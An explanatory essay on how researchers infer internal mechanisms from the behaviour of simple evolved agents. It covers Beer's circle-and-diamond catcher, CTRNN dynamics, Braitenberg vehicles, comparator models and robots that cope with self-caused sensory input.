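# Inferring internal circuits from behaviour in simple artificial agents

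## Small artificial agents and the problem of explaining them from outside

To find out what produces a behaviour, researchers can vary what an animal or machine senses, record what it does, and propose a circuit, which is a diagram of internal parts and connections that would produce those responses. A circuit proposed for an animal can go unchecked for years. Simple artificial agents let researchers test how reliable this kind of inference is, because someone can compare the proposed circuit with the agent's actual one.

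An agent, in this literature, is a simulated or robotic body with sensors, motors and a small network that controls it. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), Randall Beer argued for studying such agents by comparison with physics. Galileo made more progress with imaginary frictionless planes than he would have with real ones, and Beer thought cognitive science needed "frictionless brains". At the time, no experimenter could measure and manipulate most of an animal's nervous system along with its body and surroundings. In a simulated agent all three are code, so the experimenter can read off the strength of every connection, replay any moment and delete any unit.

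Being able to inspect these agents' networks in full is useful because nobody designed them, so nobody knows in advance what each part is for. But a complete list of the numbers that specify a network does not explain how it works. Beer's agent, which catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds, has only sixteen variables, including the object's position, and he still found it impossible to picture all of its dynamics at once.

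### Selection on behaviour alone

Such networks usually come from an evolutionary algorithm, a search procedure loosely modelled on natural selection. *Artificial Evolution* (Husbands, Harvey and colleagues, 1997) describes a simple version. The program starts with a population of random strings, each encoding a candidate controller. It scores every candidate with a fitness function, which for a robot means building the controller, letting the robot run and measuring how well it does the task. It then picks pairs of parents, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be chosen, and makes offspring by exchanging sections of the parents' strings and changing a few characters at random. The offspring replace the old population, and the cycle repeats until a stopping condition is met.

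The fitness function scores only the robot's behaviour, so any internal arrangement that earns a high score will spread, whether or not an engineer would have thought of it. Husbands and colleagues see it as an advantage that the experimenter need not assume anything about how the robot produces that behaviour.

One of their own experiments shows how much a robot's method can differ from what an onlooker would guess. The robot hung from an overhead frame and saw its surroundings through a camera, but its network received only the average brightness of up to three circular patches of the image. The algorithm evolved the size and position of those patches together with the wiring of the network. Each generation had thirty controllers and took about an hour and a half. The experimenters fixed a white paper triangle and a white rectangle of the same height and base width to one wall. The score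 rose as the robot came near the triangle and fell if it came too near the rectangle. The run started from a population that could already approach a small target, and it took about fifteen generations to produce robots that went to the triangle rather than the rectangle from each of four starting positions.

Husbands and colleagues examined the controller and found that it used only two of the patches. They roughly summarised its behaviour as turning on the spot while the two patches gave the same reading and driving straight ahead when the readings differed. With the patches placed as they were, this was enough to make the robot fixate on the sloping edge of the triangle and move towards it, although the fitness function had no term for edges or slopes. Anyone watching from outside would say that the robot could tell triangles from rectangles, and might well draw a box labelled "shape recognition"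 between camera and wheels.

The claim that nobody designed the circuit needs some qualification. People choose the body, the sensors, the task and the type of network, and Beer grants that each choice brings its own bias. In his experiments, he fixed the number of neurons and the left-right symmetry of the wiring in advance, and evolution set only the numerical values. In the triangle experiment, evolution shaped the wiring too. In both cases, the experimenter gave jobs only to the units attached to sensors and motors, so the analyst has to find out what the remaining units do, singly or together.

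### One equation and one neuron

Many of these agents run on a continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN: a network whose units change smoothly in time and feed back on one another. Each unit i obeys the equation

τᵢ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

Here sᵢ is the state of the unit, a single number, and dsᵢ/dt is the rate at which it changes. The larger the time constant τᵢ, the more slowly the unit responds. The term −sᵢ is a leak, which pulls the state back towards zero when nothing else acts on it. The sum is the unit's total input from every unit j in the network, including itself. The logistic function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve, converts each sender's state into an output between 0 and 1. The bias θⱼ shifts that curve, which changes how high the sender's state must be before its output rises much, and the gain gⱼ controls how steep the rise is. The weight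 wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from j to i, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits. Iᵢ is input from outside the network, for instance from a sensor.

The units of a CTRNN are called neurons, and Beer (2021), in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, lists the common biological interpretations: a unit can represent the average firing rate of a spiking cell, a cell that transmits graded signals without spikes, or a whole population of similar cells. He also points out that CTRNNs are universal approximators, meaning that a large enough network can imitate any smooth dynamics as closely as one likes. Knowing that an agent runs on a CTRNN therefore rules out almost no hypotheses about its internal organisation.

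A single neuron is enough to show where the trouble starts. Give it a connection to itself of weight 8, a bias of −4, a gain of 1 and no input, and measure time in units of its time constant. The equation becomes

ds/dt = −s + 8σ(s − 4)

At s = 2 the leak contributes −2 and the self-connection about +0.95, so the state falls. At s = 6 the leak contributes −6 and the self-connection about +7.05, so the state rises. The two terms cancel at three values of s (near 0.17, at 4, and near 7.83), where the state does not change.

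In dynamical systems theory, the state space of a system is the set of all combinations of values that its variables can take, and the system's activity traces a path through it. For one neuron the state space is a line, for two it is a plane, and each further neuron adds a dimension. An equilibrium point is a state at which activity stops changing. It is stable if nearby states move towards it and unstable if they move away. In the example, 0.17 and 7.83 are stable and 4 is unstable, so a neuron that starts below 4 settles at 0.17 and one that starts above 4 settles at 7.83.

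Between pulses, this neuron's state records whether the last pulse was positive or negative. Suppose the state rests at 0.17 and the neuron receives an input of 2 for four time constants. The input pushes the state past 4, and after the input ends, the state keeps rising to 7.83 and stays there. An input of −2 for the same time returns the state to 0.17.

The neuron's memory depends jointly on the weight of its self-connection, its bias and its current input, and no part beyond the neuron itself does the storing. Without the self-connection, the state would decay to zero, but a neuron with a self-connection of 3 has the same wiring diagram and no memory. Beer worked out that a single neuron can have two stable states only if its self-connection is stronger than 4, and then only for a certain range of biases. For a weight of 8, his formula puts that range between about −5.07 and −2.93. At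 a bias of −6, the same connection leaves the neuron with one resting state and no memory. A constant input has the same effect as a change of bias, so a steady input of 2 would also abolish the memory without any change to the weights.

Larger networks of this type can do much more. In *The Dynamics of Associative Learning in Evolved Model Circuits*, Phattanasri, Chiel and Beer evolved CTRNNs that learn which smells go with edible food in a given environment. If it is hard to say where the memory is in a single neuron, it will be no easier in these networks.

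Another common controller is the Markov brain, a set of logic gates that read some binary units and write to others at each time step. Evolution sets both the connections and each gate's rule. In *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012) evolved a Markov brain to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones.

### What a system does and which part does it

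The best-known statement of the difficulty is *Vehicles* (1984), a book of thought experiments about toy machines by the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg. In one of the simplest machines, two light sensors each drive the wheel on the opposite side. Light on the left speeds up the right wheel, so the vehicle turns towards the lamp and hits it at speed, and observers tend to describe this with words like "aggression". A later vehicle has several kinds of sensor, some wired to excite the motors and some to inhibit them. It seeks out certain surroundings and avoids others, and Braitenberg playfully suggests that it has a system of values. No component holds these values, and the word describes how the whole machine behaves.

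Braitenberg drew his "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention" from such cases. *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a programmer's introduction to a simulator of these machines, explains that guessing a structure from its behaviour is much harder than building a structure that produces that behaviour.

The passage behind the law, which Swarthmore's *Lab 4* (2007) reproduces for a cognitive science class, contains two claims. The first, a point of logic, is that many different mechanisms produce identical behaviour, so nobody can determine the hidden one exactly without looking inside. The second is that "when we analyze a mechanism we tend to over estimate its complexity". This is an empirical claim about observers, which a thought experiment can make plausible but cannot establish. To test it, each student in the Swarthmore class had three people watch a group of light-seeking robots, two of which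 carried lamps on their backs, and noted whether the observers imagined more elaborate controls than the robots had.

The triangle robot fits Braitenberg's suspicion fairly well. But a mechanism with few parts can still be hard to understand. Husbands and colleagues make this point about insects, which have remarkably few nerve cells, but ones that interact in intricate ways. An observer can overestimate how many parts a machine has while underestimating how much they interact.

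Recording an agent's internal activity helps to explain its behaviour, but the recordings can still support a false theory. In *On the precarious path of reverse neuro-engineering*, Marom, Meir and colleagues (2009) built a Lego vehicle whose two ultrasonic eyes stimulated a dish of living cortical neurons. A program used the order in which eight of those neurons first fired to determine which eye had sensed the nearer obstacle, and steered accordingly. The researchers then played the part of a neurophysiologist who believed that the signal lay in the total number of spikes across the dish from moment to moment, regardless of which neurons fired. They trained a standard classifier on those totals, and it identified the correct eye about 90 per cent of the time. Most laboratories would take that as good support for the theory, but the researchers knew it was false, only because they had written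 the steering program. The totals carried information about the obstacle, but nothing in the vehicle used it. An experiment that scrambled the order of firing without changing the totals would have exposed the mistake, because the steering would have failed.

The neurophysiologist in this story had recordings from about sixty neurons. Someone who has only behaviour to go on has less evidence, and is more likely to confuse what a system does with which part does it. Enough trials will confirm or refute the claim that the robot tells triangles from rectangles, which is about the whole robot in its surroundings. The claim that the robot contains a triangle detector is about a module, a part of a system that does one job and can be identified and changed separately from the rest. If there were such a detector, it should be possible to find and disable it, leaving a robot that still drives and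 steers but no longer prefers triangles.

Inferring an internal part from a machine's behaviour does little harm when the machine was manufactured. Engineers cope with complexity by dividing a machine into what Husbands and colleagues call "almost insulated subsystems", so a machine that keeps a room at a steady temperature very probably has a part that measures temperature. Evolution may also produce modules, but it does not have to, and an agent's high score is no evidence that it has them. Beer goes further and holds that behaviour arises from brain, body and environment together, so one cannot properly credit it to any of them in isolation. Even if he is right about behaviour as a whole, some part of the network might still do one identifiable job within it, and researchers have to check this for each agent. The question is when a behavioural result alone can show that such a part exists.

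## Testing an agent's behaviour as a psychophysicist would

A psychophysical test varies a stimulus in controlled steps and records how the response changes. Because these tests require no surgery on the animal, inferences from behaviour to circuit usually start with them. Before analysing the network of his circle-catching agent, Beer ran a series of these tests on the agent, often using shapes it had never encountered.

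### The agent and its task

The agent is a disc 30 units across that slides left and right along the floor while one object at a time drops towards it at constant speed. Its eye is a fan of seven rays that point upwards and span 30 degrees. When a ray hits the object, that ray's sensory neuron receives an input that grows as the object gets closer. The seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which all connect to one another and drive two motor neurons. The agent's horizontal speed is proportional to the difference between the outputs of the two motor neurons.

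The circles were 30 units across, and the diamonds were squares with sides of 30, standing on one corner. Evolution used 24 trials, with the objects' starting positions spread evenly up to 50 units to either side of the agent. The score depended only on the horizontal distance between object and agent at the end of the fall. A smaller distance was better for circles and a larger one for diamonds.

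Beer ran fourteen evolutionary searches with small variations. Seven reached an average score above 90 per cent, and he studied the best agent. It scored 99.83 per cent on the 24 trials used in evolution and 97.08 per cent on 10,000 trials with random starting positions in the same range. These are averages of a graded score, so 97.08 per cent does not mean that the agent handled 97 of every 100 objects correctly.

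The agent did worse with circles (95.08 per cent in a set of 1,000 trials) than with diamonds (99.38 per cent). It mishandled circles that started in two bands, one on each side of the centre, between the positions tested during evolution. It failed with diamonds only when they started almost directly overhead. A perfectly centred diamond always lands on the agent because the body, the network and the scene are all symmetrical, so nothing moves the agent to one side. This error follows from the symmetry alone and doesn't show how the agent sorts objects.

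In a normal trial, the agent first moves until the object is near the centre of its field of view, whatever the object's shape. It then scans by moving back and forth beneath the object. Under a circle, the sweeps shrink until the agent stops below it. Under a diamond, the agent begins similarly, but at the second change of direction it pauses and then moves further away instead of turning back.

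Beer also held an object at a fixed height, slightly off centre, instead of letting it fall. At heights of 175 and 200 units, the agent centred itself under either shape. Between 100 and 150 it scanned both, moving back and forth faster under diamonds. At 75 it centred the circle and avoided the diamond, as expected. At 50 it did the opposite, centring the diamond and avoiding the circle. The agent would not normally meet an object off centre at this height, because it would already have settled under a circle or moved away from a diamond. The reversal still counts against the simplest candidate circuit, a circle detector that drives approach whenever it is active. Such a detector would make the agent approach the circle at 50 as well as at 75, unless some further part reversed its effect at short range.

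### Shapes between a circle and a diamond

To find out where the agent divides one class from the other, Beer built objects in between. He described each outline by the distance R from the object's centre to its edge in direction φ. For the circle, R is 15 in every direction. For the diamond, in the quarter between rightward (φ = 0) and upward (φ = 90°), it is

R_diamond(φ) = 15√2 / (cos φ + sin φ)

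This comes to about 21.2 at the corners and 15 at the middle of a side. A hybrid object mixes the two outlines in the proportion α:

R(φ; α) = (1 − α) R_circle(φ) + α R_diamond(φ)

The object is a circle when α = 0 and a diamond when α = 1. The agent had met only these two extremes during evolution.

The hybrids allowed a standard test for categorical perception, the sorting of a continuous range of stimuli into classes. The textbook example is speech, where listeners hear a smoothly varying sound as one consonant up to a certain point and as another beyond it. Psychologists look for two signs of it. In labelling, the subject's responses divide the range into distinct classes. In discrimination, the subject tells two stimuli apart better when they fall on opposite sides of the boundary than when they belong to the same class.

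The agent showed both. Over 1,000 trials for each value of α, catch performance followed an S-shaped curve from catching to avoidance, with the boundary near α = 0.3. The difference in catch performance between objects 0.1 apart was largest at about the same place. But the second result adds little to the first. A human listener can name a sound in one task and judge whether two sounds are the same in another, so the two measures can give different results. The agent can only catch or avoid, so Beer had to calculate discrimination from catch performance too. The difference is therefore bound to be large wherever the labelling curve is steep.

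An agent can score well on a perceptual task without resembling human perception. In *Multisensory Perceptual Discrimination in Evolved Networks and Agents*, Rohde evolved controllers for a discrimination task with one sense or two. Some performed well but did not match the predictions of statistically optimal integration, a model of human perception in which each sense is weighted by its reliability. The shape of an agent's psychophysical curve therefore cannot be inferred from its score.

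Much of the labelling curve's gradual slope comes from averaging over the objects' starting positions. In an animal experiment, a gradual transition usually suggests noise, with the subject's answer varying from trial to trial, but this agent's equations contain no noise. When Beer plotted the results separately for each starting position, he found bands of catching and bands of avoidance. As α rose past the boundary, the agent first began to avoid objects that started near the centre or far out to the side, then those that started about 20 units away, and finally the rest.

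Unexpectedly, the agent also went back to catching many objects near α = 0.85, where they look almost like diamonds. A much smaller rise in catches appeared near 0.6. Beer was not surprised that an agent evolved on the two extremes made mistakes between them. But the starting positions switched in the same order at the 0.85 peak as at the main boundary, which suggests that the two have the same source. Beer later traced both to the timing of the scanning movements.

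### Corners and width

This agent distinguishes circles from diamonds by the diamond's left and right corners, although a person watching it would probably say that it distinguishes round things from pointed ones. The circle fits exactly inside the diamond, so the two shapes differ only in the diamond's four corners. The agent views them from below and never sees the top corner. Beer tested all eight combinations of the other three. The agent caught objects with neither side corner and moved away from objects with one or both. The bottom corner, which points straight at the agent, made very little difference.

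If pointedness were the cue, the bottom corner should matter about as much as the others. Unlike the bottom corner, the side corners make the object wider. A plain circle is 30 units across, a circle with one side corner added is about 36.2, and a full diamond is about 42.4.

The corner test only suggests that width is the property that matters, because every object in it with a side corner was also pointed at the side. To separate the two properties, Beer varied the widths of a flat horizontal line, wedges, diamonds, hybrids, and ellipses of different heights between 30 and 42.43 units. All gave a curve of the same form. The main boundary lay at a width of 33.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 between kinds of object, and the unexpected peak lay at 40.3, with a standard deviation of 1.0. The hybrid results fit these figures, since a hybrid's width is 30 + 12.43α, so the boundary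 at α = 0.3 corresponds to a width of 33.7 and the peak at α = 0.85 to 40.6.

This is strong evidence that the agent responds mainly to width, since a line and an ellipse have little else in common. However, the boundary moved slightly but consistently from one kind of object to another, which Beer takes to mean that how far an object protrudes towards the agent also has some effect.

A circuit with one part that measures width and another that triggers avoidance when the width exceeds 33 would account for the corner test and the main boundary, but it would wrongly predict that the agent avoids everything wider than 33. The agent catches many objects about 40 units wide. A second threshold could account for this peak, but nothing else in the behavioural data would support adding one.

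The width results also affect how one should describe the agent as a whole. In *Mind/body problems?*, a commentary on Beer's paper, De Pinedo and Noble argue that nobody could make sense of the agent's equations without first knowing that it catches circles and avoids diamonds. They are probably right that an analyst needs a description like this to start from. But their description is of what evolution selected the agent to do, and the agent would also catch a short horizontal line. "Catches narrow things" is more accurate, with an exception near a width of 40 and others that Beer found among diamonds wider than the standard one. Even this description fails for objects that start far enough to one side, which the agent avoids whatever their shape.

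### Changing the object in mid-fall

The tests with different shapes show what affects the outcome but not when. To find out when, Beer changed the object from a circle to a diamond, or the reverse, as it fell. If the agent still treats the object as its original shape, it had already committed by the time of the switch. Beer repeated the fall many times, making the switch later and later.

Beer's graphs of the outcome against the time of the switch had several sharp steps in both directions, which suggests that the agent did not decide at a single moment. A single moment of decision would have produced one step, because every earlier switch would change the outcome and every later one would come too late. When the object began as a circle, the agent was uncommitted while it centred itself, then largely committed to catching during the first scan, with some wavering. During later scans it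 was uncommitted again, except briefly at each change of direction. Its decision was not mostly fixed until the last change of direction, at about time 38. The pattern for diamonds was less regular. The agent was fairly committed to avoidance by the pause at about time 27, but this commitment also wavered during the final scan. Graphs for twelve starting positions showed the same general pattern.

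Beer says that these results, taken at face value, mean the agent repeatedly makes and unmakes its decision. He concludes that the decision is a process that extends over time, and that it makes no sense to place it before the movement that expresses it.

"Committed" here means only that a switch at this instant would not change where the agent ends up. This can be true at one instant and false at the next without the agent having stored a decision and then lost it. Every position of the object pushes the agent's movement one way or the other, and the push differs between circles and diamonds. A switch swaps one set of pushes for the other in the middle of a scan, while the agent's network is still partly responding to what came before. Whether the agent then catches the object depends on where both are and on the state of the network. Beer explains the jagged graphs in this way. An agent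 can also appear committed simply because an avoided diamond has left its field of view, where a change to the object cannot affect it.

In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, the philosopher Andy Clark objected to the conclusion about decisions on the grounds that Beer's criterion amounts to irreversible commitment to a response. People often seem to make a firm decision and change it later, sometimes without any new information, and Clark sees no reason to deny that they had decided the first time. They can also make a move while knowing that it is wrong. Clark imagines a child playing the circle-and-diamond task as a video game, who sees at once that she has gone the wrong way but cannot correct it in time, so her movement does not match her judgement. The only evidence of a judgement in Beer's agent is its movements, so a switching test cannot distinguish a decision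 the agent later reversed from one it never made. Clark's objection does not affect the measurements themselves, but it limits what they can show about decisions in creatures that can express them in more than one way.

### A second agent for the same task

In *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, an undated MIT course paper, Fitzpatrick evolved a new agent for the task. The title alludes to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that researchers study a whole invented creature, such as a three-wheeled iguana from Mars. Fitzpatrick worked from an earlier paper by Beer, which set out the task and asked, without answering, whether a successful agent would contain circle and diamond detectors. His network had the same arrangement of seven sensory neurons, five interneurons and two motor neurons. The eye was wider, with its outermost rays 30 degrees to either side of the vertical. With a population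 of 100, the search took several thousand generations to produce a fully competent agent.

Five neurons that all act on one another are hard to analyse directly, so Fitzpatrick began with behavioural tests and used the results to narrow down what to look for inside. In the switching test, his graphs had one step in each direction. If he changed the shape before the step, the agent responded to the new shape, so what it had seen until then did not matter. If he changed it after the step, the agent carried on as before, even with the object in full view, so what it saw from then on did not matter either. The shape therefore mattered only around the step, which fell between 50 and 100 time steps into a trial of about 300.

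For the width test, he presented circles and diamonds of many sizes. The agent treated a circle 42.4 units across as a diamond, and a diamond shrunk to a width of 30 as a circle. Circles and diamonds of the same width gave almost identical results. The agent approached objects between about 20 and 30 units wide and avoided wider and narrower ones. The graph, which ran up to a width of 60, showed no second region of catching like the one Beer found near 40. Every agent that Fitzpatrick evolved for this task relied on width in some way. He guessed that Beer's did too, and Beer's own tests support this.

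Fitzpatrick then asked which of the seven sensors carried the information. He tried blinding them one at a time, but the results were ambiguous. A blinded agent may fail to approach the object, or lack the feedback it needs to stay underneath, and either failure can hide the effect of blinding on its ability to tell the shapes apart. So he let one sensor respond as if the object were the opposite shape, while the other six received the normal input. The altered sensor's reading then changed only when the difference between circle and diamond affected it, so its other contributions to the behaviour stayed in place.

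This method showed that only two sensors mattered much. For an object that started on the agent's right, these were the rightmost sensor and the one just left of centre. For an object that started on the left, they were the mirror-image pair. During the sensitive period, a diamond activated both sensors of the pair at once for a while, whereas a circle activated them one after the other, with a gap in between.

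Such a gap can indicate width because the object slides left across the agent's field of view as the agent moves right to get under it. A narrow object leaves the rightmost ray before it reaches the ray left of centre, while a wide one touches both at the same time. The rays spread apart with distance, so the gap depends on the object's distance as well as its width. The agent had to distinguish widths of 30 and 42.4, which differ enough to leave room for some error.

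For objects of intermediate width, the length of the gap correlated strongly with the agent's behaviour. Anything else that changes with width would correlate too, so Fitzpatrick varied the gap artificially to test whether it was the cue. Doing so could shift the agent from full attraction to full repulsion. He also replaced the graded sensor readings with either a high value or zero, which removed the fine information about distance. The agent still told the shapes apart and became only slightly less efficient at catching. This fits a mechanism that depends on when the two sensors are active and makes little use of how strongly they respond.

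Fitzpatrick also tried to remove the width cue by evolving agents with circles and diamonds of equal width. The best agent moved to a standard distance from the object at a standard time, then drifted closer or further away depending on small differences in its sensor readings. This agent was not very robust. In another variant, the agent had to catch circles that fell straight and avoid circles that wriggled as they fell. It first moved close to every object, then waited until a wriggle was easy to detect. The cues an agent uses therefore depend a good deal on which ones the task makes available. In the original task, the experimenter intended the agent to tell circles from diamonds, but the chosen sizes let it earn the same score more easily by using width.

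### Why the two agents respond differently to a switch

Both agents catch circles, avoid diamonds and rely mainly on width, but they react differently to a switch. The most likely explanation is that they obtain the information in different ways. In Fitzpatrick's agent, the difference between two sensors' activity arises while the object crosses a particular pair of rays, and the shape has little influence on the agent's behaviour after that. Beer's agent sweeps across the object several times, and the object's width affects how far each sweep goes and where the agent turns. A switch can therefore change the outcome at many moments, and in either direction.

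No object changed shape during evolution, so an agent that fixes its course early and one that can still correct it could score equally well. The switching test reveals the difference because it puts both agents in a situation that selection never covered. The hybrid shapes and the stationary objects also put agents in such situations. Neither author worked out why his search produced the kind of agent it did. The two agents' eyes differed in width, the searches differed in detail, and chance also affects the outcome of any search.

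The two width curves alone could show only that some process in each agent depends on width, not how either agent registers it. Fitzpatrick found the gap only after he had controlled the sensors one by one. That identified the signal entering the network but not the neurons that respond to it, so he disturbed individual neurons to look for them.

The switching tests leave a similar question open. When the agent's response no longer changes with the object, the agent may have stored its decision in memory, but its position could also explain this. An agent that has moved away from an object receives different input from one that sits underneath it, and this difference may be enough to keep each of them on its course. Fitzpatrick found large differences in interneuron activity late in the trial, but further tests showed that the agent's distance from the object caused these differences rather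 than resulting from them.

Experiments with agents that have no memory support this possibility. Van Dartel, Sprinkhuizen-Kuyper and colleagues (2005), in *Reactive agents and perceptual ambiguity*, compared controllers with and without internal memory on a task that also required agents to move to categorise objects. Even without memory, agents coped with sensory states that called for different responses on different occasions. They used their surroundings as an external store, and could organise their behaviour around stimuli that were no longer present. Mirolli (2012), in *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents*, re-examined Beer's kind of task and found that agents with no internal states could reach high performance. He found internal states that represented something outside the agent only after he modified the task. The network of Beer's agent carries traces of earlier input,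 and its performance depends on them, but Beer had to change the speed of its neurons to find this out.

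## Comparators as explanations of behaviour

A comparator is a module that receives two quantities and outputs their difference or which is larger. The simple width circuit that failed for Beer's agent would have contained one, because it had to check the measured width against a limit of 33. Researchers have proposed comparators to explain how people judge sizes, how animals recognise the effects of their own movements and how both keep track of time. They usually find that responses depend on the difference between two quantities, describe the responses well with a formula that contains a minus sign, and then propose a circuit with a part that does the subtraction.

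### From a minus sign to a module

Suppose that a subject receives two stimuli of sizes x₁ and x₂, one after the other, and says whether the second was larger. In the textbook model, each stimulus produces an internal reading equal to its true size plus random noise with a standard deviation of σ. A comparator subtracts the first reading from the second, and the subject answers "second larger" if the result is positive. If the noise in one reading is independent of the noise in the other, the variances add, so the difference has a standard deviation of σ√2. This gives

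P("second larger") = Φ((x₂ − x₁)/(σ√2))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. With σ = 1, the subject answers "second larger" half the time when the stimuli are equal, 76 per cent of the time when the second exceeds the first by 1, and 92 per cent of the time when it exceeds it by 2.

The model makes testable predictions. Accuracy should be the same 76 per cent for 10 against 11 as for 50 against 51. If a fixed, noiseless limit replaces one stimulus, accuracy for a difference of 1 should rise to Φ(1), or 84 per cent, because only one reading then varies.

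A subject that passes these tests behaves as though it subtracted one reading from another. The derivation of the formula includes that subtraction, but the formula itself relates only stimuli to answers, so a circuit with no part that subtracts may produce the same probabilities.

The version with a fixed limit, or criterion, suits tasks like Beer's, in which the agent meets one object at a time. Beer did not propose a comparator for his agent, but it is easy to write one down. Let the agent measure an object's width w and compare it with a criterion c:

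P(avoid) = Φ((w − c)/σ)

If c is 33.1, the average boundary in Beer's tests, the agent is equally likely to catch or avoid an object of that width. The agent has no noise, so σ has to stand for the effect of different starting positions. With σ = 2, the formula gives 6 per cent avoidance for the standard circle, which is 30 units wide, and 94 per cent for the circle with one side corner, which is 36.2 units wide. Beer found roughly this pattern.

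At the unexpected peak in catching, at a width of 40.3, the formula gives more than 99.9 per cent avoidance. Changing c and σ would not fix this, because the curve always rises with width. Fitzpatrick's agent departs from the formula at small widths, since it avoids very narrow objects as well as wide ones. For both agents, the formula would have looked correct if the experimenter had tested only widths close to the main boundary.

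### Subtracting the effects of one's own movements

When an animal turns its head, the scene sweeps across its eyes much as it would if the scene itself had moved. In 1950, the physiologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed that the nervous system uses a comparator to tell the two cases apart. When the brain issues a motor command, it keeps a copy, the efference copy, and checks it against the sensory input that the movement causes, which they called reafference. In later versions of the theory, the brain uses the copy to predict that input and subtracts the prediction:

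e = s − ŝ

Here s is the actual input, ŝ is the predicted input, and the brain treats the remainder e as coming from outside.

Some of the evidence came from a hoverfly, which turns with the stripes when it is inside a rotating striped drum. In a stationary drum, the fly's own turns also make the stripes sweep past its eyes, yet this reflex doesn't stop it from turning. To test whether the fly switches the reflex off when it moves by itself, the experimenters twisted its head through 180 degrees and fixed it there, which reversed the direction in which the stripes appeared to move. The fly then spun in circles. If the reflex had been off, the reversal should not have affected the fly's own turns.

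The comparator explains the spinning. With the head in its normal position, s = ŝ, so e = 0 and the reflex is not triggered. With the head reversed, s = −ŝ, so e = −2ŝ, and the reflex pushes the fly further in the direction it was already turning. The experiment is strong evidence against the switch but weaker evidence for the subtraction, because the reflex might always be on and merely be too weak to stop a deliberate turn. Reversing the head would then make the reflex strengthen the turn instead of opposing it, and the fly would spin even if it had predicted nothing.

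*A match does not make a sense* (Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius, 2019) describes how researchers extended the comparator, after it was well established in research on motor control, to the sense of agency, the experience of causing events by acting. On this view, people feel that they caused an event when the predicted input matches the actual input. In a typical experiment, adults move while watching the effect on a screen. The more the experimenters distort the effect, the more often the adults judge that they did not produce it. Infants as young as three months respond differently to a live view of their own legs and a distorted one, and some researchers take this as a sign of an emerging sense of agency. Others have built match detectors into robots in the hope of giving them a sense of agency.

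Zaadnoordijk and colleagues object that a match shows only that two signals are equal. To have a sense of agency, one must also represent one's action as the cause of the event, and nothing in the comparator does this. Adults may do it with other abilities that researchers take for granted in their experiments, but researchers cannot assume that infants or robots have those abilities. The objection does not affect the comparator's role in motor control, but it shows how researchers can come to use a part proposed for one job to explain a much larger one without adding anything to it.

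### Robots that could have subtracted

The comparator can also explain sensory attenuation, the finding that self-caused stimuli feel weaker than external ones. In one experiment, people feel a force on a finger and try to reproduce it by pressing on that finger with the other hand. They consistently press too hard, which suggests that their own push feels weaker than it is. The usual explanation is that the brain predicts the sensation and subtracts the prediction from the actual input.

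Garner and Egbert (2022), in *Embodiment enables non-predictive ways of coping with self-caused sensory stimuli*, tested whether an agent needs this mechanism to cope with input that it causes itself. They evolved controllers for a simulated two-wheeled robot that had to reach a light and stay near it. The controller was a CTRNN with two sensory neurons, six interneurons and two motor neurons. Each sensory neuron received a mixture of light and interference from the motor on the same side:

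s′ = (1 − λ)s + λψ(m)

Here, s is the light reading, m is the motor's activity, the function ψ turns this activity into interference, and λ sets the proportions of the mixture. The main experiments used λ = 0.5.

Garner and Egbert designed the problem so that predicting and subtracting the interference would solve it perfectly. The interference was added to the light reading, so subtracting it would recover that reading. The interneurons received signals from the motor neurons, which gave them the information they needed to predict the interference.

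Garner and Egbert first evolved controllers without interference. The best one repeatedly drove the robot backwards until light suddenly struck the right sensor, then forwards until the light disappeared from view. They then evolved descendants of this population with one of three kinds of interference. In every case, the best controller coped by changing how the robot moved or how its sensory neurons responded, and they found no reliance on prediction.

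The first kind of interference occurred only when a motor ran at more than half its maximum activity. The best controller from five populations slowed the left motor enough to avoid causing this interference, even though the fitness function rewarded speed and subtraction would have let the robot keep its old speed. The left motor's activity stayed between −0.42 and −0.32, whereas in the ancestor it had ranged from −0.96 to 0.10. On some paths the right motor ran fast and interfered with the right sensor, while the left sensor stayed clear and faced the light.

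The second kind of interference grew with the square of the motor's activity, so a moving robot could not avoid it. The evolved controller kept the left motor within a narrow range and timed bursts of the right motor to coincide with light striking the right sensor. The interference then strengthened the signal from the light instead of hiding it. When Garner and Egbert removed the interference, the robot approached the light successfully from only two of twelve starting arrangements.

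They take this failure to show that the controller had come to depend on the interference. But the test would not by itself rule out a comparator. A robot that subtracted a prediction would also go wrong if the predicted input stopped arriving, because it would keep subtracting the prediction. The changes in the robot's movements are better evidence, since a controller that subtracted the interference accurately would not have needed to slow a motor or time its bursts.

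The third kind of interference was a wave whose frequency depended on how the motor had been running, so the robot could not hold it steady. Part of the explanation for how the robot still detected light lay in its sensory neurons. Their biases had evolved to be so high that, with light on the sensor, their output stayed near its maximum throughout the wave. Without light, the output dropped at every trough. The rest of the network could therefore detect light from the absence of drops, without tracking the wave's phase. The robot's movements made the difference clearer by speeding up the wave and keeping each exposure to light long.

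Coping with self-caused input did not require a comparator in these robots, even where one would have worked perfectly. This undermines the argument that the brain must subtract because the task demands it. Animals may still have comparators, and Garner and Egbert acknowledge evidence that motor activity influences sensory processing in several species. All the controllers evolved from one population that could already find the light, which favoured solutions close to its strategy. The robots also did not reproduce sensory attenuation as people experience it, so the explanation of the force experiment remains open.

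*From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) distinguishes between a network using its own actions in prediction and keeping a readable record of them. Ye used a trained recurrent network with 192 internal dimensions to predict a signal with four channels, one of which was changed by the network's own action. In a control version, random noise with similar statistics replaced the action, so the change no longer depended on the network's state. When Ye disconnected the action, prediction accuracy recovered to 74.8 per cent of its baseline in the first version and 57.2 per cent in the control. Ye takes the difference as evidence that the network had learned which changes it caused.

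Ye then tested whether a simple classifier could tell from the network's internal state that it had recently acted. In the 50 steps after an action stopped, the classifier detected the action only 12.3 per cent of the time, although the network had been trained directly to store this information. Giving the network a fading trace of its own actions as an extra input raised the figure to 56.5 per cent.

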